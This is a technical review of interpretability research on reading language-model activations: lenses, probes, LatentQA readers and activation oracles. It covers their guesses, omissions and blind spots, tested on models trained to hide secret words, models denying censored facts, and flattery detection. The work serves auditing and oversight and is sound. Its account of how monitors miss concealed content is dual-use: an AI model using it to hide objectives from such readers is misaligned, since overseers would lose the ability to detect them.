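When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the "spider" part of the vector makes the answer "eight" more likely, because the later layers use it to retrieve a number of legs. In most other prompts, the same part would not make "eight" more likely, but it would still make the model more likely to mention spiders. Because the lens averages over prompts, it shows "spider" but not what the model is using that concept for.

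Averaging is more misleading when the text can reverse a concept's effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a direction raises the score of the word "true" by 3 in 900 of the prompts and lowers it by 5 in the other 100. The average effect is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2. The lens therefore treats this direction as raising the score of "true" in every text, including texts like the 100 where it lowers the score.

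Averaging fixes how the lens translates a vector, but the vector still comes from the text under study. An averaged lens can therefore find a context-dependent meaning if the model has combined the context into the vector in a familiar form.

### The same phrase, sincere and sarcastic

A sarcastic remark may use the same words as a sincere one, so the difference has to come from the context. Gong and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the same phrase in two conversations, one of which made it sarcastic, and the model's replies were similar. They then applied Concept Lens at layer 17 to rank phrases by how well they matched a vector. "Humour or irony" ranked 3rd in the sarcastic conversation and 4,930th in the sincere one.

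The phrase was the same in both cases, so the vector must have contained information from the conversation. Irony is fairly abstract and depends entirely on context, yet a method built on an averaged lens apparently detected it from a single vector.

This is only one pair of conversations, though, and the researchers chose it as an illustration. The vector might encode a simpler difference, such as that something had gone wrong earlier in the sarcastic conversation, and "humour or irony" might be the closest phrase available. A more convincing test would use many phrases and place each one in a sarcastic conversation, a sincere one, and one that is unhappy but sincere. It could also check whether a reader that sees only the vector would write that the remark was ironic or repeat its literal meaning, as with the green broccoli.

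### Familiar words with new meanings

A text can even change what a word stands for. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid. They generated a text by moving from each word to one of its neighbours, and gave it to Llama-3.1-8B without describing the grid. Once the text was long enough, the average vectors for the words also formed a grid. When the words were arranged on a ring instead, with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, their vectors were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26.

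The old meaning persisted more when the words already had an order. The researchers placed the days of the week around a ring in shuffled order and examined the directions along which the days' vectors varied most. The two strongest directions still showed the days in their usual circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough text, the model's predictions followed the new order.

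The strongest content of a vector is therefore not always the content that matters for the model's answer. Park and colleagues did not test a reader, but one that described only the most prominent content of these vectors would report an ordinary Monday and miss Monday's role in this text. Someone who expected the usual circle would find it and might not look for other structure.

The new meaning can also fade when the word appears again. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, repeated the grid experiment with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B. The models usually named a valid neighbour when they continued the sequence directly, but did much worse when the sequence was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply. The vectors in the sequence reflected the grid about equally well in both cases.

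In a second task, the prompt gave the sequence and then examples of a rule that mapped each word to another word on the grid, such as the one two steps below it. The models did poorly overall, reaching about 40% accuracy on the smallest grid. Some models exceeded 75% on that grid when the prompt stated every word's coordinates, so the rule was not the main difficulty. Lepori and colleagues found that the vectors of the same words reflected the grid less faithfully in the examples than in the original sequence. They call the learned structure largely "inert", meaning that the vectors contain it but the model does not use it for the new task.

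A description of a word's vector can therefore reveal different things depending on where the word appears in the text. A faithful description of the vector for "apple" in the original sequence could include the word's place on the grid, but this would be a poor guide to how the model answers later questions. When "apple" appears in the examples, a faithful description of its vector might include little more than the fruit.

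An explicit definition can also change. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, using 870 ordered pairs from a list of 30 words. For example, they told it to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then complete "The cat chased the tiny gray". On average, the redefinition raised the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in the example) from 0% to 59% and lowered the probability of the usual word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%.

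The researchers then inserted another sentence between the instruction and the text to be completed. This sentence had little effect without an instruction, but when there was one, the result depended on how the sentence and the instruction fitted together. The text to be completed in the lower two rows of the table was about posting something in a stamped envelope, for which "letter" is the usual word.

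| Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "letter" means mouse | "The letter eats crumbs" | almost none |
| "letter" means mouse | "The mouse eats crumbs" | returns to "mouse" |
| "mouse" means letter | "The letter eats crumbs" | returns to "letter" |
| "mouse" means letter | "The mouse eats crumbs" | "mouse" becomes less likely, but "letter" does not replace it |

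Goworek and Dubossarsky measured only the model's output, and they acknowledge that the probabilities may reflect which word the model tends to write rather than how it interprets the word. But reading the vectors at the instruction could also mislead, because they stay fixed once computed: each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. If those vectors encode "letter means mouse", they will still encode it after a later sentence has reversed the model's behaviour. An accurate description of them could therefore no longer match how the model uses the word.

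### Directions that reverse during a conversation

In these experiments, the text changed the meaning of particular words. The abstract properties that interest people who monitor models, such as whether a model treats a statement as true, can shift as well. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied this mainly in Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes/no questions with both possible answers, and trained a linear probe on the vector at "Yes" or "No" to tell true answers from false ones. They measured how well the probe separated them with a margin:

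$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^{+}) - \phi(q_i, a_i^{-})\big]$$

Here φ is the probe's score, q<sub>i</sub> is a question, and a<sub>i</sub><sup>+</sup> and a<sub>i</sub><sup>−</sup> are its true and false answers. The margin is positive when the true answers score higher overall and negative when the false answers do.

With no earlier conversation, the margin was clearly positive. Then the user said it was "opposite day" and asked for false answers. After a few examples, the margin became negative, so the probe now classed false answers as factual. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed. One possible explanation is that both probes had found something like "the answer expected of me" rather than truth or ethics. In most conversations, the expected answer is also the true or ethical one.

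To rule out the simplest version of this, Lampinen and colleagues trained a new probe to identify the true answer in both ordinary and opposite-day conversations. They then gave the model scripts of longer conversations, as if it had taken part in them. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. After these conversations, the new probe still worked for general science questions, but it reversed for questions about the topic under discussion. The model's own answers changed in the same way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 99% to 95% on the general questions and from 78% to zero on questions about chakras.

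A probe can therefore pass a test on general facts in the middle of a conversation while being wrong about the subject of that conversation. Someone using it as a lie detector would probably check it on questions with known answers, which are the least likely to reveal the problem. A reader that learned on short texts to translate a direction as "this is true" has the same problem. Its description would be fluent and consistent with its training, but it could be the opposite of the model's current position.

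The reversals seem to depend on the role the model is playing. In a script where two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the margin switched back and forth with the speaker. Science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had much less effect, even when they made similar claims. When the researchers added an exchange to the chakra conversation in which the model criticises its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered. Lampinen and colleagues therefore prefer to describe the change as role-play rather than a new belief. On this view, the direction may have meant roughly "true for the character I am playing" throughout, and labelling it "true" was a mistake.

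These results come from only a few conversations. People disagree about whether a model is conscious, although the chakra questions are less ambiguous. The reversals were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the 4-billion-parameter one showed little change. The probe read the vector after the answer was already in the text, so the results cannot show that this direction caused the answer.

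In a separate steering experiment, the researchers used vectors from just before the answer to find a direction that made the model more likely to say "Yes", then added it in different contexts. With no earlier conversation, it worked as expected on the chakra questions, but after the chakra conversation it made the model more likely to say "No". On the consciousness questions, the effect was similar before and after the conversation. Testing a direction in one long conversation therefore does not guarantee that it will work in another. The safest check would be to test it again within the conversation under study, on questions about its topic, but this requires knowing which answers the model treats as true at that point, which is what the probe was supposed to find out.

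## Whether a description comes from the vector or from the reader

When a reader describes the purple broccoli in the source text as green, the error comes from the reader's own knowledge, and anyone who has the text can spot it. The same knowledge can also produce correct answers, which are much harder to recognise as guesses. This problem is most serious for trained readers, because they are fluent and often correct.

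### Training a reader on questions and answers

Training a reader requires vectors with known content, but nobody knows everything a vector encodes. In *LatentQA* (2026, first published online in December 2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt solve this by putting known content into the vectors. They give the target model an instruction, such as to behave like a pirate, followed by an ordinary request, such as "What color is the sky?", and save its vectors. Another model, OpenAI's o1-preview, writes questions and answers about the instruction, such as a question about the model's goal with the answer "To sail the Seven Seas". Each training example consists of the vectors, a question and its answer.

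A reader could simply copy the word "pirate" from the vectors at the instruction, so in some examples the researchers supply only the vectors at the request. Because the request comes later in the text, attention may have carried information about the pirate to its vectors.

The reader starts as a copy of the target model, in this case Llama-3-8B. It receives vectors from layer 15 at its own input layer, and training adjusts its weights φ to make the correct answer more likely:

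$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(h,\,q,\,a)}\big[\log P_\phi(a \mid h,\, q)\big]$$

Here h stands for the vectors, q for the question and a for the answer. The dataset has 16,732 examples, covering goals, personas and facts stated in the prompt. The formula favours a correct answer whatever its source, so training also encourages the reader to guess when the question alone makes an answer likely.

In one test, a hidden instruction told the target model to play one of 25 scientists while it responded to unrelated requests. The reader received only the vectors at the user's messages, and GPT-4 used the reader's answers to pick the scientist. This succeeded 18.7 percentage points more often than showing GPT-4 the whole conversation, and 77.3 points more often than SelfIE. On six kinds of factual question, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport, the reader averaged 70%, linear probes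 38%, and Patchscopes 32%.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their reader may hallucinate, but argue that a hallucinating reader could not score so well on these tests. Other groups have since trained readers on the Pan group's data, although *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method from the released code and model.

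### Activation oracles

In December 2025, Karvonen and colleagues extended this training to about a million examples and called the resulting readers activation oracles. They kept the LatentQA questions and added yes/no questions from seven existing datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. They also included a task that needs no labels. The oracle receives the vectors of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. This task accounts for roughly 600,000 of the examples.

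The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each vector. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add the target's vector v<sub>i</sub> to the oracle's own vector h<sub>i</sub> at that placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The fraction keeps the direction of v<sub>i</sub> but not its length, so the added vector is always as long as the oracle's own vector, h<sub>i</sub>. Replacing h<sub>i</sub>, as LatentQA does, made the vectors grow too large during training.

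The main tests used models that withhold information. In the game Taboo, each of 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle was trained only on vectors from the original model, but it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks.

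An accuracy of 21% also means most answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues say the oracle often guesses because it was never trained to express uncertainty.

### What a model can answer from the text alone

In 2025, Li and colleagues raised a more basic objection, that a reader can answer many questions correctly without any privileged information. They call information privileged if people can get it by inspecting a model's internal state but not by prompting the model. The reader can instead recover the source text from the vectors and answer from its own knowledge, as any language model could if it had the text. Later papers call this text inversion.

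The researchers first checked whether the usual tests require the vectors. They gave an ordinary copy of Llama-3.1-8B only the source text and questions about the same six kinds of fact that Pan and colleagues used. It answered 64% correctly, matching the average for the LatentQA reader they had trained, while Patchscopes reached 38%. With Ministral-8B, accuracy was 68% from the text alone, 61% for the LatentQA reader and 27% for Patchscopes. High accuracy on these questions therefore doesn't show that a reader has learned anything about the target model beyond its input.

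This explanation requires the vectors to contain enough of the text. In the reconstruction experiment by Li and colleagues described earlier, a model using text recovered from all positions matched the LatentQA reader's 64% accuracy. Text recovered from one vector gave much higher accuracy than the roughly 10% that Patchscopes achieved with one source layer and one insertion layer. The readers could therefore have succeeded by recovering the text, but this experiment cannot show that they did.

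### When the target and the reader know different things

The third step tests the reader on facts that only the target has learned. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a country and a favourite food, and fine-tuned the target on biographies of these people. They then gave the target new questions that named a person but did not contain the answer, and asked the reader for the attribute.

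In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so someone with a Portuguese-sounding name might come from Brazil. The second version shuffled the attributes among the people. The third used made-up names and attributes. The table shows the accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the six attributes.

| Method | Attributes fit the names | Attributes shuffled | Everything made up |
|---|---|---|---|
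| Text only, no vectors | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LatentQA reader | 33% | 4% | 0% |

The LatentQA reader's accuracy almost disappeared once the answer could no longer be guessed from a name. For countries, it fell from 72% to 3%. When the reader received vectors from the target model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes kept some accuracy on sports and board games, probably because it makes one attempt per insertion layer and there are few common sports to guess from.

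Li and colleagues then taught the made-up facts to the reader as well. In this version, with more people and at most ten possible values per attribute, the LatentQA reader averaged 24%. When they taught the facts only to the reader, it still averaged 27%, so its accuracy didn't depend on whether the target had been taught them too.

A faithful reader that knows the ten possible values could score about 10% in the last test by guessing, so the researchers are too strict in arguing that it would have scored zero. A linear probe recovered only 25% of the facts from the target's vectors, so the vectors may also have encoded them weakly. The experiment is good evidence that readers fill gaps with their own knowledge, but weaker evidence about how they treat facts that the vector encodes clearly.

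Giving the reader all the information the target has learned is not a general solution either. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles trained from models that already had an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour in the target.

### Why abstract questions are hit hardest

A motive or a belief, unlike a secret word, is often easy to guess from the topic of a conversation. In a post accompanying their paper, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a target model that has noticed several details about a user without concluding that the user is Irish. An oracle that has learned to predict where users come from might combine these details itself and report that the model believes the user is Irish, even though the vector contains only the details.

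The value of a report depends on how much more often the reader makes it when the vector encodes the concept:

$$\text{evidence ratio} = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{concept encoded})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{concept not encoded})}$$

Suppose an oracle reads a transcript about blackmail and can report that the model is weighing an ethical concern. It makes this report 90% of the time when the vector encodes such a concern, and 75% of the time when the vector encodes only the topic. The ratio of these rates is 1.2, so a report raises the probability that the vector encodes the concern from 50% to only 55%. Now suppose a second oracle names "moon" 21% of the time when that is the secret word, and 0.5% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 42, so an answer of "moon" raises the probability that it is the secret word from 50% to about 98%. (All of these rates except the 21% are invented.)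 The second oracle usually fails to find the word, but its positive answers are much stronger evidence than the first oracle's.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports this problem in a test of whether an oracle could detect real concealment by a model. Qwen3-32B has learned facts about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests that it denies or refuses to discuss. When asked whether the model was hiding something, an oracle distinguished sensitive subjects from banal ones every time. But an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript did about as well on most prompts and sometimes gave more detail. The oracle also revealed censored facts more readily when it received no vectors. It had learned the same facts in its original training, and its later training seems to have made it less likely to withhold them.

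The question can also suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles for Claude Opus 4.6 on the LatentQA data, simple rewordings of the questions shifted the test scores by about 10% in either direction. One pair of wordings was "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?". The second names the abstract concept the investigator hopes to find, so an oracle can answer yes without reading anything from the vector. The oracles also confidently invented explanations. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one gave a reason about making brand names memorable.

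For this reason, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to a concept that appears in an unprompted description, such as Russian, which their natural language autoencoder mentioned repeatedly, although these descriptions also contain confabulations. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) removes the cue by using two models. One network reconstructs a text from the vector without seeing any question, and a separate model answers the question from that text alone, so the question cannot influence what the first network reads out. The second model can still add its own knowledge, and a method designed to reconstruct the source text may miss what the target model inferred from it.

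### Answers that are not in the text

One reply to the objection is to use tests that text inversion cannot pass, such as Taboo, where the secret word never appears in the conversation. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* gave identical text to three copies of a model with different secret words. A natural language autoencoder trained on the original model produced three different answers. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the vectors.

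Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with shuffled biographies. Their oracles for three open models named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained readers, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Training on more varied examples therefore helped readers find facts that were only in the target's weights. The low scores may be partly due to how the targets learned these facts. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open questions about these people correctly but were close to chance on yes/no versions, which suggests that they had not learned the facts robustly.

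These tests all look for a particular word or fact that fine-tuning added to the model. Jakkli and colleagues tested for something closer to an abstract state, whether a problem lacks the information needed to solve it. For example, one version of a problem gave a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its floor area. They found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred in the model's reasoning for both complete and incomplete problems, and gave the oracle the fragments' vectors from each version.

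The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases. It never correctly identified the missing information, and it reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where nothing was. The target model may not have represented the gap, in which case the oracle could not have read it from the vectors. The researchers did not train a probe to check whether the vectors at these fragments differed when information was missing.

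In another test, the researchers asked the oracle why the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and only about 5% remained after the researchers removed answers that a model could also give from the preceding text alone.

The oracle did better in a steering experiment. The researchers added a small amount of a "pirate" direction to the target model, too little to change its text noticeably. A language model found no difference in the text, but the oracle detected the change. This is a single example with a rather conspicuous concept, but the oracle could not have inferred the answer from the text.

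### The AObench suite

In June 2026, Bauer and colleagues released AObench, a set of eleven tests for activation oracles. The tests include Taboo, predicting the answer to an exam question before the model has finished reasoning, and detecting whether the model is flattering the user. Two tests measure whether the oracle invents details and whether its answers are too vague to be wrong. Vagueness had been a common problem. Jakkli and colleagues classed 49.4% of the answers they collected as vague or generic.

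The cleanest test for text inversion is to give the oracle vectors taken from the same tokens in different contexts and check whether its answers change in a meaningful way. A change can still come from earlier text that attention carried into the vectors, so the test can rule out that the oracle is copying nearby words, but not that it is inferring its answer from the wider topic.

The researchers also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write new training questions with text inversion in mind. It split a model's written reasoning into two parts and wrote questions about the second part. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but possibly answerable from its vectors. By contrast, Bauer and colleagues think that many LatentQA questions ask for details that are hard to recover from the vectors, which may teach a reader to guess.

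With these questions and several other changes, the chance-adjusted score rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the score for avoiding invented details rose to 84.6%. Yes/no questions needed a different measure, because the oracles for Qwen models tend to answer "No" whatever the question. On one test for flattery, the original oracle's answers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. But when the researchers scored responses by comparing the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", a flattering response scored higher than an honest one 83% of the time. Some of the earlier negative results may therefore be due more to a bias towards one answer than to missing information.

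A footnote describes a control relevant to the objection. The researchers trained a model on the same tasks but gave it all the preceding text instead of the vectors, and it performed about as well as the oracle. They ran this only once, early in the project, and do not consider it strong evidence. If the result holds up, oracles would have little advantage for monitoring a model whose text is available. They could still help show what a particular vector contains, or how a fine-tuned model differs from its original.

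### Whether the reader can tell when it is right

If readers sometimes guess, a reliable measure of confidence would help people decide which answers to trust. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model* Internals, compared five measures on four oracles, using Taboo and 6,000 samples for each combination:

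- the probability the oracle gives to the word it wrote
- how often the most common answer appears among 20 sampled answers
- a number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes when asked how confident it is
- the probabilities it gives to five fixed labels, from "very low" to "very high"
- the probability it gives to each of the 20 possible secret words, when the researchers supply the list.

The table shows the accuracy with and without the list. The last three columns give the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means the confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones.

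| Oracle | Accuracy, free text | Accuracy, list supplied | Written number | Agreement of 20 answers | List supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The confidence scores that the oracles wrote were useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, and the Qwen3.6-27B oracle gave higher scores on average when it was wrong. Agreement among sampled answers worked much better. Bauer and colleagues had already kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, which raised accuracy on Taboo from 46.6% to 94.3% but discarded about four fifths of the items.

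Supplying the list works best because it removes competition from generic words. Suppose that an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.40, "password" 0.20, the correct word "blue" 0.10, and the other 19 candidates 0.02 in total. In free text it will most likely write "secret". With the list C, only the candidates count:

$$P(c \mid \text{list}) = \frac{P(c)}{\sum_{c' \in C} P(c')}$$

The probability of "blue" becomes 0.10 / 0.12, or 83%. In the experiment, nearly all the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and scoring the list recovered the secret word in a third to a half of these cases. The oracle had often extracted the word and failed to write it. (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies such omissions.)

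An investigator who suspects a hidden objective usually has no list of candidate objectives to score. Torrielli and colleagues call this the hardest case and the most important for auditing. The number of possible objectives is unlimited, and each can be worded in many ways, so nobody can score them all. A list that omits the true objective can also mislead, because the probabilities still add up to one and a wrong candidate ranks first. Candidates for an abstract concept may also overlap. For example, "wants approval" and "avoids conflict" could both be partly right.

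Measuring agreement among sampled answers doesn't require a list, but someone has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. Agreement alone also doesn't show whether the oracle read the answer from the vector or guessed it from the topic. In Taboo, the topic so rarely gives away the secret word that agreement is a good sign the oracle read it from the vector. But if an oracle concludes from a blackmail transcript that the model has ethical concerns, all 20 answers may agree because the topic makes that guess obvious.

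Comparing different kinds of reader might help, but their descriptions often differ. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same vectors to an activation oracle and a natural language autoencoder and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts. Even if two readers agree, both may have inferred the same plausible motive from the topic. A more direct check would be to keep the topic fixed, vary whether the target has the motive, and see whether the reader's answer changes.

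## Content that is present but not reported

Readers also leave out content that the vector contains, as the Taboo oracles did when they wrote "secret" instead of the word they had extracted. An omission is harder to notice than an invention, because it leaves no claim to check. If the descriptions of a model's vectors never mention a hidden objective, the model may not have one, or the reader may have missed it. Experiments that plant known content in a model can show how often readers miss it.

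### Oracles that learn to ignore a word

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, from July 2026, found that an oracle read a model worse after training on that model's own vectors. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo, each with one of five secret words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). Cooperative copies gave hints, and strict copies learned to refuse when someone tried to extract the word. The cooperative copies trained only on Taboo named their word in at most 2.3% of replies.

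The researchers then trained a set of oracles on the same questions and answers, changing only the model that supplied the vectors. They trained the base oracle on vectors from the original Qwen3-8B, which had no secret word, and each of the other oracles on vectors from one of the Taboo models. The test question was always "What is the secret word in this text?", and an answer counted as correct if it contained the word.

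The table shows the results for cooperative models trained only on Taboo, averaged over the five words.

| Reply that supplied the vectors | Base oracle | Oracle trained on a different word | Oracle trained on the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hint about the word | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| A response to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| A response to "think about your word, but don't say it" | 82% | 51% | 18% |
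| A fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| An answer to an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For hints, training on any Taboo model lowered the oracle's score by about 23 percentage points, and training on a model with the same word lowered it by another 36. So part of the loss is a general decline in reading ability, and the rest is specific to that word. For the neutral replies, the general decline explains nearly all of the loss.

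In one test, several oracles received vectors from a model trained to hide both "leaf" and "moon". For hints, the base oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 6.0% and "moon" 32.0%. The leaf oracle gave "leaf" 1.1% and "moon" 23.9%, and the moon oracle gave "leaf" 6.9% and "moon" 14.3%. All three received the same vectors, so the differences must come from the oracles.

The size of the blind spot depends heavily on how the target model was trained. When ordinary conversations made up half of the target's training data, the three success rates for hints were 78%, 73% and 66%. For strict models trained only on Taboo, they were 44%, 39% and 37%. Even the base oracle missed the word more than half the time on these strict models, and the extra loss for the same word was tiny. The study covers only one base model and five common nouns.

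The paper does not establish why the blind spot develops. A plausible reason is that a model trained only on Taboo carries a trace of its word in most of its vectors, while the oracle's training questions are about other things. Because the trace never helps answer those questions, the oracle would learn to ignore it. If so, an oracle trained on a model with a hidden objective could learn to ignore the objective because it is always there. Nobody has tested this, although it would fit the earlier finding that oracles trained from models with an unusual behaviour rarely identified that behaviour.

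The zeros in the last row of the table are hard to interpret. A Taboo model doesn't need its secret word to answer questions like "What is 15 times 27?", which served as a control. Yet linear probes could identify from the vectors which of the five words the model had been trained on, with at least 98% accuracy. The probes may instead have detected which fine-tuned copy produced the vectors, since vectors from the same copies appeared in both the training and test data.

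The researchers looked for the word itself by subtracting the original model's average vector from the Taboo model's and applying the logit lens to the difference. For the cooperative models trained only on Taboo, "moon" ranked 352nd of 151,936 tokens on unrelated questions and "leaf" 734th, far above chance, but "book" ranked about 47,000th. Some of these vectors therefore seem to have contained a weak trace of the word that no oracle reported, while others may have contained only evidence that the model had been fine-tuned.

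### Where the word gets lost

For hints, the base oracle named the word 94% of the time, so the target's vectors clearly contained it and the failure must be in the other oracles. The researchers argue that these oracles still extract the word but do not turn it into the right output, and they offer three kinds of evidence.

In layer 33, close to the end of the model, linear probes trained on the oracle's own hidden vectors from while it wrote its answer picked the right word out of five about 93% of the time for hints. Their accuracy was nearly the same for the base oracle and the ones with a blind spot. With the logit lens, however, the oracles differed greatly at the same layer. For hints from the cooperative leaf model, "leaf" ranked 3rd in the base oracle, 68th in the moon oracle and 8,788th in the leaf oracle. The gap between the base oracle and the others was small in early layers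 and grew towards the output.

The probe result is weaker than it looks because the researchers averaged the vectors over all the tokens of the oracle's answer, so a probe could use the answer itself. If an oracle regularly writes "tree" for the leaf model, a probe can identify the model from that word alone. Such near misses were common. The success rate of the same-word oracles rose from 35% to 51% when close associates also counted. The probes were also about 98% accurate at layer 4, although the appendix says the target's vectors enter the oracle at layer 18. If that is correct, any information about the word at layer 4 must have come from text that the oracle had already written.

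The third test is more convincing because it changes the oracle. The researchers removed the effect of the oracle's training from six layers at a time and measured the probability of the secret word. Removing it from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability for all five words, by factors of 1.5 to 3.0. For "flag" the probability rose from 25% to 73%, and for "wave" from 13% to 37%. Removing it from the first six layers reduced the probability to almost zero, presumably because the oracle can't do the task without the training in those layers. The test used only 20 hints per word, but the pattern was consistent.

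The oracle could therefore still extract the word from the vectors once the changes in its middle layers were removed. This is good evidence that training had taught it to suppress or redirect the word. It is less clear that the fault lies in the final wording of the answer. If the vectors enter at layer 18, layers 18 to 23 are also the first to process them, and the oracle may already be handling the word differently there.

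The blind oracles gave little sign that anything was wrong. With hints from the leaf model, the leaf oracle gave its preferred answer a probability of 86% but "leaf" only 28%. The base oracle gave its preferred answer 80% and "leaf" 63%. Choosing the more confident oracle would therefore have meant choosing the wrong one.

### Readers that need a different format

An untrained reader can miss content for a much simpler reason, which is that the vector arrives in a format the reader does not expect. The adapters that Pepper and colleagues placed in front of an otherwise unchanged model show how small the necessary correction can be. Their simplest successful version is

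$$f(h) = \alpha h + b$$

α is a single number that rescales the vector, and b is an offset vector added every time. For Llama-3.1-8B, the adapter has 4,097 trained numbers, and the model's 8 billion weights stay unchanged. The adapter raised the share of Wikipedia topics that the model identified from 1.3% to 79.4%. The 93.7% reported earlier came from a larger adapter, which multiplies the vector by a full matrix and has 16.8 million trained numbers.

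The small adapter's result is more informative. Since α and b are the same for every vector, they cannot supply the information that separates the topics. That information must already have been in the vectors, in a form the frozen model could use after a shift and a change of scale. Most of the untrained reader's failures on this test were therefore due to the vectors' format.

The offset accounts for most of the reduction in prediction error. In a comparison on components from sparse autoencoders, adjusting only the scale reduced the error from 4.83 to 4.54, while adding the offset reduced it to 1.79. When Pepper and colleagues put in a zero vector, so that only the offset remained, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training data. An adapter trained on descriptions in capital letters also produced capitals. The offset seems to determine what kind of text the model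 writes, and the vector determines the subject.

A larger model alone does not solve the problem. At every size of Qwen-2.5 tested, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, the right topic was among the 100 closest matches to the untrained reader's description less than 2% of the time. Trained adapters improved steadily as the models grew.

An adapter that works for one kind of vector may fail on another. The next table compares topics with components from two sets of sparse autoencoders, Llama Scope and Goodfire. To score a component's description, the researchers had a model write texts that fitted the description and counted how many activated the component. Each method could try six descriptions per vector.

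| Reader | Wikipedia topics identified | Llama Scope texts that worked | Goodfire texts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.3% | 30.1% | 36.4% |
| Scale and offset, trained on topics | 79.4% | 39.3% | 47.0% |
| Full matrix, trained on topics | 93.7% | 22.1% | 32.0% |
| Scale and offset, trained on Llama Scope | 8.7% | 46.1% | 52.1% |
| Scale and offset, trained on Goodfire | 8.4% | 47.6% | 59.2% |

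The full matrix did best on topics but worse than no adapter on the components. Pepper and colleagues trace this to the topic vectors, which vary mostly along about 200 of their 4,096 dimensions. Fitting a matrix to them does little to preserve the other directions. A good score on concrete topics is therefore weak evidence that the same reader would report, for example, a moral consideration, and the training that produced the score may even have made this less likely.

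A reader that can report a concept usually omits it from most of its descriptions. In the test with unstated names such as Plato, the small adapter produced the name in at least one description for most questions. On the questions where both it and the untrained reader succeeded, the name appeared in only 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions across all layers and positions, and in 0.38% of the untrained reader's. At those rates, 20 descriptions chosen at random would all omit the name about 42% of the time with the adapter and about 93% of the time with the untrained reader. Some positions come before the model has enough text to infer the name, so descriptions from those positions should omit it.

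### What the target model can put into words

A better reader could recover the content in these cases, but other content may be harder to report because of how the target model represents it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* separates each vector into a part that the model can readily put into words and a remainder. The verbalizable part is the closest approximation to the vector that a few Jacobian lens directions, usually no more than 25, can form. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the vectors beyond what random directions would explain.

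Gurnee and colleagues tested whether a model's reports depend on the verbalizable part of a concept's vector. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then to name it. Before it answered, they swapped either the verbalizable part or the remainder of that item's vector for the same part of another item's vector, keeping the two changes equally large. Changing the verbalizable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Changing the remainder did so in only 5%, even though the remainder contained about 93% of the variation in the concept vectors. This rate fell to zero when they also prevented the change from affecting the concept's lens directions in later layers.

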